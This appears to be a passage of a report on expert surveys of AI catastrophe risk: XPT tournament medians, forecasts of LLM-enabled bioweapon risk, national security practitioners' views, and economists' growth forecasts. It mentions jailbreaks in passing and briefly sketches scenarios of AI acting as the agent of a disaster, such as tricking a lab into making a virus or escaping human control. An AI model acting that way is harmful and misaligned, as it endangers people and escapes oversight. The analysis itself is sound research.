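| A list of harms to research, with a box for "other" | 6 of 300 (2%) | 994 | 294 (30%) |
| An open question about the biggest threat to humankind | 150 of 300 (50%) | 850 | 150 (18%) |
| A list that includes extinction, with no limit on choices | 270 of 300 (90%) | 730 | 30 (4%) |

If *b* is the share of scientists who hold a belief and *m* is the chance that a believer mentions it, believers make up *b*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *bm*) of those who don't mention it. When *m* is close to zero, this is almost exactly *b*, so we learn almost nothing from a scientist's silence. In the first survey, 30% of the scientists who didn't mention extinction believe in it, the same share as in the whole group. In the third, only 4% do, so someone who didn't tick extinction very probably doesn't believe in it.

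The European Research Council survey is close to the first case. Its risk questions were about AI in the scientific process, so a grantee who feared an AI takeover would have had to go off topic to say so. They also covered only the period up to 2030, and someone can think that AI has a 20% chance of ending humanity this century without expecting that to happen within seven years. On generative AI, grantees could pick only three answers, and most had more immediate problems to pick. They could have mentioned extinction in the "other" box, but a busy grantee is unlikely to use it for a worry that the question doesn't seem to be about.

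The laureates' poll is closer to the second case, but its numbers are still hard to interpret. Two of the 50 laureates named AI as the biggest threat, which would suggest that about four took AI risk seriously if half of those who did would have named it, or about twenty if only one in ten would have. We can't tell which estimate is closer, because nobody asked the laureates for a probability.

Respondents not mentioning catastrophe is good evidence that they aren't concerned about it only if the survey listed it and let them choose it without giving up another answer. The AI Impacts survey came close to this by having researchers rate each scenario separately. Since 46% were highly concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals, it is fair to conclude that the other 54% were not highly concerned. The European Research Council could have learned something similar about its grantees by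 adding loss of control to its list, ideally with a later date than 2030.

Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a survey in which the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction before 2050, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a technical university in Gothenburg, put the risk between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group said that too little was known to give an estimate, so any median or mean would leave them out.

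The survey has too few respondents to show how common such views are among scientists, and three colleagues at one university may well have influenced each other. But it does show that some scientists outside machine learning put the risk very high. If one of these mathematicians had filled in the European questionnaire on generative AI, he could have ticked false information, research integrity and overreliance, and his answers would have been indistinguishable from those of other respondents.

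## Biosecurity, nuclear and climate experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament

Most general surveys of researchers don't include a question about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, did include one, and its participants included 33 specialists in biosecurity, nuclear weapons and climate. The tournament's best-known expert figure, a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, comes from the AI experts alone. The nuclear specialists' median was probably about 3% too, but it is based on forecasts from only a dozen or so people, too few to show whether nuclear specialists in general are closer to AI experts or to superforecasters.

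### Who took part

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* counts 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The experts worked in five areas:

- 32 in AI
- 15 in long-run risks to humanity generally
- 12 in biorisk, meaning dangers from natural and engineered pathogens
- 12 in nuclear risk
- 9 in climate

The tournament's experts ranged from well-published AI researchers to graduate students in synthetic biology. The institute recruited them partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so they aren't a representative sample of their professions.

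The 15 specialists in long-run risk work in a field where AI is one of the main dangers studied, and the institute treats them as a separate group. The "non-domain experts" on AI are therefore the 33 people in biorisk, nuclear risk and climate.

In accounts of the tournament, the word "experts" refers to different people in different places:

| Median probability by 2100 | Who the "domain experts" are |
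| --- | --- |
| 3% for extinction caused by AI | AI experts |
| 0.5% for extinction caused by nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts |
| 6% for extinction from any cause | Experts from all the fields |

*XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, another post about the tournament, uses "XPT expert" to mean any expert, whatever their field. Even the organisers can mix up the figures. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, correctly gives the AI experts' figure as 3% in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Later in the interview he recalls the extinction risk from AI as 6% for AI experts and 1% for superforecasters, but those are the medians for extinction from all causes.

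### How the tournament worked

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams of either superforecasters or experts, and the expert teams could mix fields. In the third stage the organisers merged expert teams with superforecaster teams, and in the fourth each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at each stage and had to explain them in writing. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the forecasts to estimate the risk of biological catastrophes.

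Nuclear specialists could revise their forecasts for AI before giving a final number. From the second stage onwards, they could have shared a team with AI experts, and they might simply have adopted those experts' view. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that specialists and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. Experts could still have influenced one another, but the Forecasting Research Institute also reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The nuclear specialists therefore probably held roughly the same opinions about AI before the tournament as after it.

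The tournament had 59 questions. Every participant answered the central ones about catastrophe and extinction, and also received a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions on topics such as the cost of the largest AI training run. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, and participants could read about three pages on what would count as an existential catastrophe caused by AI.

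The organisers put the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens in separate surveys rather than the main tournament, because its funders worried that discussing them could spread dangerous information. The biosecurity specialists therefore had months to debate whether AI would cause human extinction, but gave their forecasts for engineered pathogens in a one-off survey.

Participants can't wait until 2050 or 2100 to be paid for accurate forecasts, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and the superforecasters would say. A climate scientist might put extinction from AI by 2100 at 1%, and guess that the superforecasters' median would be 0.5% and the experts' 4%. Her score would depend on those two guesses and not on her own 1%.

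The method gives participants a reason to understand one another's arguments. Some evidence suggests that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts also make better short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether this holds for events decades away. The organisers also gave prizes for good written explanations. Neither reward depends on being right about extinction, so the long-range answers are more careful than ordinary survey answers but not much easier to check.

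### The AI experts and the superforecasters

The AI experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for both outcomes at every date, as Hadshar's summary of the AI results shows.

| Median probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe: 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe: 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction: 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
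| AI extinction: 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

In relative terms, the two groups disagreed most about the near future. The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 was one in 5,000, which was 200 times the superforecasters' median of one in a million. For extinction by 2100, the AI experts' median was only about eight times as high. Both groups considered extinction by 2030 very unlikely.

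Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. The AI experts expected it in 2046 and the superforecasters in 2060, under a definition based on a long list of capabilities. After the tournament, the organisers asked how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as AI that can cheaply substitute for human labour or that transforms the world just as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, which was still half the 2% that the AI experts had given without that assumption. The AI experts' median rose to 6%.

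The groups also disagreed about how advanced AI would affect the economy. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The superforecasters seem to have expected AI to become very capable without changing the world nearly as fast.

Within both groups, the people best at predicting others' forecasts, a skill measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates of risk. Only five AI experts were in the top fifth on this measure. Their medians for 2100 were 3% for catastrophe and 0.24% for extinction, compared with 12% and 3% for all AI experts. Karger and colleagues also found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range risk estimates. The most worried experts may have poor judgement about AI as well as about their colleagues,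 or they may know few sceptics. Hadshar points out that superforecasters beat experts at predicting others' forecasts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

### What the other specialists thought about AI

Hadshar's summary gives no medians for the 33 specialists in biorisk, nuclear risk and climate. The institute's full report, about 800 pages long, separates domain experts from non-domain experts on each question, but the shorter accounts that most people read leave out the non-domain experts.

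The nuclear specialists' median forecasts of extinction from AI were most likely 0.075% by 2030, 1.2% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. These figures come from a reader who analysed the anonymised forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute has made public. The reader reports them in a garbled sentence that mentions both nuclear risk and extinction from AI. They are unlikely to be about nuclear risk, because Karger puts the nuclear experts' median for nuclear extinction by 2100 at only 0.5%. They also can't be the AI experts' medians copied by mistake, since those are different for 2030 and 2050. The figures are still provisional, because the reader counted 14 nuclear specialists and the institute counted 12.

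If that figure is right, the nuclear specialists agreed with the AI experts on the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. They also thought AI was roughly six times as likely as nuclear weapons to wipe out humanity. One possible reason is that they know how hard it would be for a nuclear war to kill everyone, and assumed fewer such limits for a technology they knew less well.

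A rough calculation from the same public data fits this picture. The data contain 163 forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100. Subtracting those of the 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts leaves 46, which must come from the other experts, including those in long-run risk. Seven participants answered exactly zero, and the median of the remaining 156 forecasts was about 1%, so at least 78 people gave 1% or more. If a third of the superforecasters and four-fifths of the AI experts were among them, they make up about 52 of the 78. The other 26 would be more than half of the 46 other experts, whose median would then be 1% or higher. But these two shares are guesses, and if nearly half of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, the other experts' median could be below 1%.

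The reader's analysis has no separate medians for the biosecurity or climate specialists. Rankings of the dangers by experts usually combine answers from different people. *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), a blog post about the results, gives the experts' medians for a catastrophe by 2100 as 12% for AI, 8% for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pathogens, and concludes that experts saw AI as 50% more likely than nuclear war to cause one. But the 12% comes from AI experts, the 8% from nuclear experts and the 3% from biosecurity experts, so these medians don't show whether biosecurity experts thought AI was more or less likely than pathogens to cause a catastrophe.

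The post's figures also need checking against the institute's, because the post gives the experts' estimate of the total risk of catastrophe as 28.95%, while the institute gives it as 20%.

The surveys before and after the tournament asked everyone to compare the dangers by dividing resources among them. Participants allocated the extra $10,000 for avoiding existential risks, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. Hadshar reports that experts gave AI the largest share every time.

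This doesn't show that the outside specialists put AI first, because 32 of the 80 experts worked on AI. If those 32 had given AI 60% of the money and the other 48 had given it 15%, the average would be (32 × 60% + 48 × 15%) / 80 = 33%, which could still be the largest share.

The correlation between forecasts is better evidence that the outside specialists took AI seriously. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons. The nuclear experts were more worried about nuclear weapons than the superforecasters were, so they were probably also more worried about AI. This is uncertain, because a correlation across all participants may not hold among the twelve nuclear experts.

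Experts and superforecasters gave nearly identical medians, about 0.004%, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. The experts therefore probably did not give high numbers for every rare event. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, which gives both groups the same starting point. There is no such record for extinction from AI or nuclear weapons, and the experts were far more pessimistic than the superforecasters about those risks. The tournament may also have attracted specialists who already took existential risk seriously.

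Some of the arguments about AI concerned subjects that the outside specialists knew well. In their written explanations, teams named nuclear weapons, bioweapons and attacks on supply chains as ways AI could kill everyone. Sceptics replied that the logistics would be extremely difficult, that people would defend themselves, and that AI would have little incentive to make the great effort needed to kill the millions who live in very remote places. A biosecurity specialist can judge whether an engineered pathogen could reach isolated communities, and a nuclear specialist can judge how much of the world would survive a large exchange of warheads, but neither has special knowledge of whether an AI system would want to cause such a catastrophe or get the chance. The institute pooled all the teams' arguments in its summary and did not report which profession made each one.

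### How much a dozen answers can show

The median of twelve answers is a very imprecise guide to what a profession thinks. If we drew twelve nuclear specialists at random from all those in the world, each one's answer would be equally likely to fall above or below the profession's true median. The true median would lie between the third and tenth of the twelve ranked answers unless two or fewer answers fell on one side of it.

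Twelve coins can land in 2¹² = 4,096 ways. Of these, 1 + 12 + 66 = 79 have two heads or fewer, and another 79 have two tails or fewer. The range from the third to the tenth answer therefore misses the true median with probability 158 / 4,096, or 3.9%, which makes it a confidence interval of just over 95%. The range from the fourth to the ninth would miss it about 15% of the time.

If the twelve had given these probabilities of extinction from AI: 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 4%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 20% and 50%, their median would be 3%, the same as the AI experts'. But the interval would run from the third answer, 0.05%, to the tenth, 10%, so it would also include the superforecasters' 0.38%. The twelve could come from a profession that largely agrees with AI experts or one that largely agrees with superforecasters.

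The same method gives intervals for the other groups:

| Group | Number of people | 95% interval for the median, in ranked answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climate experts | 9 | 2nd to 8th |
| Biorisk or nuclear experts | 12 each | 3rd to 10th |
| Experts in long-run risk | 15 | 4th to 12th |
| AI experts who answered on extinction | 29 | 9th to 21st |
| Biorisk, nuclear and climate experts together | 33 | 11th to 23rd |
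| Superforecasters | 88 | 35th to 54th |

For the nine climate experts, the interval leaves out only the highest and lowest answers. The five AI experts with the best reciprocal scores are too few for a 95% interval of this kind, because even the full range of their answers would contain the true median only 93.75% of the time.

Combining the three outside fields gives a more useful interval, but for a mixed group rather than any one profession. If climate scientists thought AI harmless and biosecurity specialists thought it very dangerous, the combined median would describe neither group's view. The calculation also assumes that the experts were a random sample, but they volunteered for a long tournament about threats to humanity. Adding more volunteers like them would narrow the interval without removing the bias from self-selection.

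### Disagreement within the groups

Members of the same group disagreed far more than the medians suggest. The median superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, but readers who analysed the public data found that the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. Six of the seven people who answered exactly zero were superforecasters.

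The AI experts agreed somewhat more about 2100. Apart from two very low answers, their estimates were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty. For extinction by 2030, however, their highest estimate was around ten billion times their lowest. The 15 specialists in long-run risk were the most united about 2100, with answers that differed by a factor of ten to a hundred.

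Participants also disagreed more about AI than about nuclear weapons. Leaving out forecasts of zero, and then the highest and lowest 5% of the rest, estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37% for AI, and from about seven in a million to 4% for nuclear weapons. The top of the range is about nine times higher for AI, so a good part of the extra disagreement comes from people who considered extinction from AI quite likely.

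Some of the spread at the low end probably reflects difficulty with tiny numbers rather than different beliefs about AI. Few people have practice telling one in a million from one in a billion, and members of the public gave very different answers when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction in odds instead of percentages. But someone who answers 0.1% and someone who answers 37% clearly disagree about the world. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so their records on short-range questions can't show which of them to believe.

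## Specialists asked about AI as a danger within their own field

A virologist may doubt that AI will ever turn on humanity and still think that it makes a deadly epidemic more likely. In her view, AI is an *aggravating factor*, which makes an existing danger more likely or worse while people still do the harm, through malice or by mistake. She doubts that it will be the *agent* of a disaster, a system that kills or displaces people in pursuit of its own aim. Believing in one of these dangers doesn't imply believing in the other. A machine learning researcher who fears a takeover could think that chatbots add little to what a terrorist can find in a textbook.

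If a terrorist uses a chatbot to make a virus, AI is an aggravating factor, but if an AI system, for reasons of its own, tricks a laboratory into making the same virus, AI is the agent. The epidemic could be identical in both cases, so respondents asked about deaths "caused by AI" may have to decide for themselves whether to count the terrorist's epidemic.

In the XPT, biosecurity and nuclear specialists estimated the chance of extinction from AI, a technology most of them didn't study. They know much more about whether AI makes pathogens or nuclear weapons more dangerous.

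### The 2025 study of AI and epidemics

The best numbers on AI as an aggravating factor come from Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The Forecasting Research Institute announced the results in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, and called the survey the largest study so far of expert views on how LLMs might enable the use of bioweapons.

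The 46 experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering biology consortium, and researchers at think tanks that work on biosecurity. Twenty-seven reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity alone, and 8 in laboratory biology alone. The team also recruited people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and they presumably already took the subject seriously.

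Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They estimated it again under thirteen scenarios in which tests in early 2026 showed that LLMs had gained some ability, and under other scenarios with safeguards in place.

| What the experts assumed | Median risk of such an epidemic in 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
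| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with both kinds of safeguard | 0.4% |

The troubleshooting test, the Virology Capabilities Test, measures the ability to work out why a laboratory experiment has gone wrong. Some of the other abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts'. The 0.3% includes epidemics that would have happened without a chatbot's help, so it isn't an estimate of the risk from AI. The experts connected AI with the increase of about 1.2 percentage points.

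Under the first safeguard, companies would have to keep their most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody could download and alter them, and protect them against "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Under the second, major economies would require makers of custom DNA and similar molecules to screen their customers and orders. With both in place, the median estimate fell by 0.85 points, about nine-tenths of the 0.95-point increase. That reduction depends on governments and companies adopting the safeguards, which participants assumed and did not forecast.

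### AI passed the test, but the estimate didn't rise

AI had already met the condition behind the 1.5% figure when the study came out in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model could match a group of top-performing virologists on the test as of April 2025. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. The institute thinks AI has probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

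A later survey by the institute again found a median estimate of 0.3% for the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, which suggests that experts do not now put the yearly risk at 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts some time after August 2025, and report the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. If anything, the estimate should have been higher than before, because an outbreak now also counted if it did $1 trillion of damage with fewer deaths.

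The survey accompanied a laboratory trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It compared novices who had only the internet with novices who could also use LLMs from the summer of 2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless type of virus used in research.

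| Share of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The LLMs gave no detectable help. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the respondents answered again, knowing this result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

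The virologists expected far more novices to succeed, with or without AI, than the superforecasters did. This doesn't fit the idea that laboratory experts are sceptical because they know how hard the work is. The virologists' forecasts were also the least accurate, but only 17 virologists took part, so the difference could be due to chance.

Part of the reason the estimate didn't rise to 1.5% may be the sample, since the respondents were different people and 30 of the 77 were superforecasters. I suspect the more important reason is that a conditional forecast isn't a forecast of what one event will cause.

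Most participants in the 2025 study thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. When asked to imagine that it had done so by early 2026, they may have pictured AI progressing much faster in every respect, including in laboratory work. A model passed the test without such rapid progress overall, so there was less reason to be alarmed.

The respondents did think that practical help would matter. When they imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices with LLMs succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, their median estimate of the outbreak's probability rose to 0.7%. Parry and colleagues also report that in the first survey, a quarter of the respondents gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher.

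### Why 14% over ten years is not an extinction risk

Yearly risks look small beside estimates for a whole century, so converting them to a longer period makes them easier to compare. If the risk is *p* each year, and one year's outcome doesn't affect the next, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

- At 0.3% a year, this is 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or about 3%.
- At 1.5% a year, it is 1 − 0.985¹⁰, or about 14%.

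The experts gave estimates only for 2028. Extending them over a decade assumes that the risk stays constant, but both AI and the defences against epidemics are likely to change in that time.

The 14% isn't directly comparable with the AI experts' forecasts in the XPT, which were 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 3% for extinction. The biological study counts an epidemic once it kills 100,000 people, while the XPT's catastrophe had to kill about 800 million. COVID-19 killed many times more than 100,000 people but far fewer than 800 million. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that biologists are more worried than AI experts.

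The 14% also includes epidemics in which AI plays no part, and it applies only if AI has the ability described in the scenario. To estimate the chance of extinction from it, we would need to know what fraction of epidemics this size would go on to kill almost everyone. If two biologists both answered 14%, but one put that fraction at one in 100,000 and the other at one in 100, their implied chances of extinction over the decade would be about one in 700,000 and one in 700.

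### Nuclear command and the security specialists

A partial search found no comparable poll in which nuclear specialists estimate the probability of nuclear war with and without AI. The closest is a survey of American security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, report that 111 of the 350 people invited completed it between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Most respondents were current or former government officials, not scientists. The team recruited them through professional networks, with support from the Future of Life Institute, and concedes that people who consider AI an important issue are probably overrepresented.

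Forty-two people, mostly specialists in defence or in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, answered an optional section on nuclear weapons. It asked what they thought of integrating current and near-term AI into nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. Half (21 people) found this concerning, including 29% who thought the risks clearly outweighed the benefits. Another 29% were neutral or had mixed views, and 21% (nine people) were positive.

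The specialists' main fear was an accident. 62% put erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations among their top three risks, and 62% included automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, in situations where time is short. Several described a false warning during a crisis that hurries leaders into a nuclear launch. In that scenario AI makes the danger worse, but people still make the decision. 59% also wanted to use AI to help verify arms control treaties, so many of the specialists thought it could reduce nuclear danger too.

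The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes similar views among more than 60 people from the nuclear, security and AI policy communities, who met in Washington in February 2026. They considered AI less risky in weapons research than in support of launch decisions, where they thought it could be extremely risky. One panellist argued that slow human communication can calm a crisis, so a faster system may be more dangerous. The participants discussed these views but weren't polled, and the report doesn't count how many held each one.

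Only 25 people answered the practitioner survey's section on chemical and biological weapons. A third said AI already meaningfully increases the risk of bioweapon development, and another 37% expected it to within two or three years. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mauro (2026) quotes Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who found more agreement in these responses than in her conversations with people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. That is one person's impression, but it is a reason not to treat these 25 as representative of biologists. Some biologists have acted on the worry, including protein designers who signed public commitments on the responsible use of AI.

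The practitioner survey is most useful for comparing the two beliefs, because the same people answered questions about both. Asked for the top three threats from AI to American national security, 72% chose misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 39% chose humans gradually ceding agency to AI. Yet the median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Most put the chance of extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%. They seem to have thought humanity would usually survive a loss of control, or to have counted smaller failures as loss of control, such as a program that escapes its operators for a few days.

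According to the survey's foreword, a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave usable answers to both questions. Of those 56, 61% put the risk at or above their acceptable level, which is about 34 people, or 31% of the full sample. About nine of the 34 chose the same range for both questions.

### International relations scholars and climate scientists

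International relations scholars study how states end up at war, so they could judge whether AI makes a crisis between nuclear powers harder to control. The Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project regularly polls these scholars across the United States. In July 2024 it contacted 5,087 of them, and 379 answered at least one question, a response rate of about 7.5%.

A partial search found no TRIP question about AI and catastrophe. *Snap Poll 18* (Powers and Tierney, 2023) lists unrest in Russia, immigration and President Biden's foreign policy among its topics. *Snap Poll 19 Report* (Tierney, 2024) lists trade, Ukraine and the use of nuclear weapons, among others. *Snap Poll 24 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) covers a March 2026 poll about the Iran war. The 2023 and 2024 lists give only examples, so those polls could have included a question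 about AI.

No poll of climate scientists about AI turned up either, though that search was also incomplete. The nine climate experts in the XPT estimated the risk of extinction from AI, but those estimates are little guide to whether they think AI will make climate change worse. A useful poll would have climate scientists forecast warming with and without rapid growth in AI, since data centres use a great deal of electricity but AI might also speed up research on clean energy. They could make those forecasts from their own expertise, whatever they thought about machines taking over.

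## Economists: expected growth, disruption and the missing question about catastrophe

Economists have forecast the effects of AI in unusual detail. The typical economist expects the American economy to keep growing at about its present rate, and only somewhat faster if AI surpasses humans at most tasks by 2030. The main study of these expectations doesn't appear to have included a question about the probability of a catastrophe. The growth forecasts put at best a loose upper limit of about 10% on that probability.

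*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and the team paid the experts $100 an hour, so the answers probably reflect much more thought than answers to a typical opinion poll.

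### Which economists answered

To count as an economist, a participant needed a PhD in economics or a related field and had to work as an economist for an organisation in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Most also needed either 300 citations or a post at one of the 100 top-ranked economics institutions. The team looked for candidates among people who had written much-cited papers on AI, technology and growth, speakers at events on AI and the economy, and staff at those 100 institutions. It also invited every winner of the Nobel prize in economics.

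The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describes the 69 as "leading economists". Of these, 24 work on the economics of AI and 43 on growth and technological change. Only two came from the group of well-known economists, which included the Nobel laureates. The study therefore shows what specialists in technology and growth expect, but gives very little evidence of what the most famous economists expect.

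Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts of all kinds, and 147 (3%) completed the survey, although 26 of those did not meet the criteria. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced, and more often male and European than those invited. The team gave more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups to correct for differences in experience and continent. They couldn't correct for interest in AI, because nobody knows how interested the people who declined were.

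The response rate was even lower at the AI companies. Bayesian Investor's *FRI’s Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by one of the superforecasters who took part, points out that only 30 of about 2,200 listed industry professionals completed the survey. The blogger suspects that those who saw the least impact from AI were the most willing to take time off work for the survey.

### Three scenarios for 2030

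Participants divided 100% among three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a human can.
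- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, cuts years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could match the cost and reliability of human work. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not businesses use it, and don't specify whether the systems do what their owners want.

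On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. AI specialists gave the rapid scenario 16.1% and superforecasters gave it 12.6%. These differences between groups were much smaller than those among the economists, a quarter of whom gave the rapid scenario 6.7% or less while another quarter gave it at least 20%.

These figures may already be somewhat low. The median economist on LEAP, the monthly expert panel, gave the rapid scenario 20% when asked the same question in February 2026, compared with 10% for the median economist in the main study. The panel's median computer scientist gave it 15%, so its economists, if anything, expected faster progress.

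### What economists expect by 2050

The table shows the economists' median forecasts for the United States. The growth figures for 2050 cover only the five years leading up to it.

| | Recent figure | 2050, all things considered | 2050, if progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
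| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |
| Average life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

Even with rapid progress, these numbers have precedents. American growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, and the richest tenth last held 80% of the country's wealth in the late 1930s. AI would account for only part of the fall in the share of people working, because the population is also ageing. Karger and colleagues attribute to AI the 4.2-percentage-point gap between the slow scenario (59.2%) and the rapid one (55.0%). In a population of about 270 million, that is roughly 10 million workers after rounding down.

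The economists were far from certain about these medians. Assuming rapid progress, their typical 80% range was 1.0% to 7.0% for yearly growth and 45.5% to 61% for the share of adults in the workforce.

Other groups expected faster growth from the same technology. The AI specialists' median forecast for growth under rapid progress was 5.3%. In LEAP's shorter version of the survey, the median computer scientist said 5.5% and the median economist 4.0%. The superforecaster who blogs as Bayesian Investor expected 32% a year between 2030 and 2050, reasoning that machines able to do human work would have the same effect as a fast-growing population.

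To explain why machines that outperform people at most tasks would add only one percentage point to growth, economists most often wrote that new technologies take time to put to use, pointing to electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned trade wars, ageing, and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues concede that participants may have stuck too closely to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. The blogger agrees, and thinks many of the forecasts will prove too cautious by a factor of about ten.

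### What the economists disagree about

Economists could disagree about growth because they expect AI to progress at different speeds, or because they expect different effects from equally capable AI. To separate these explanations, the study splits the variance of the forecasts, a measure of their spread, into four parts. The team combined the slow and moderate scenarios for this analysis.

| Source of the spread in economists' forecasts | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Share of adults in the workforce, 2050 |
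| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

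Most of the spread comes from each economist being very unsure about the future, not from economists disagreeing with each other. Almost all of their disagreement about growth in 2030 (16.1 of 16.4 points) is about what effects AI would have at a given level of ability.

Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), an approving blog post, quotes a social media thread that puts the variance between scenarios at 5.2% and attributes it to disagreement about AI's capabilities. The paper's table gives 5.1% for growth in 2030, with only 0.3% coming from disagreement and 4.9% from individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario to expect.

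The 0.3% is so small partly because economists expect similar growth in each scenario. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 3.3% with rapid progress and 2.3% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 6.7% chance and the other 20%. The first expects average growth of about 2.4% (0.067 × 3.3% + 0.933 × 2.3%). The second thinks rapid progress is three times as likely but expects only slightly higher average growth, 2.5%.

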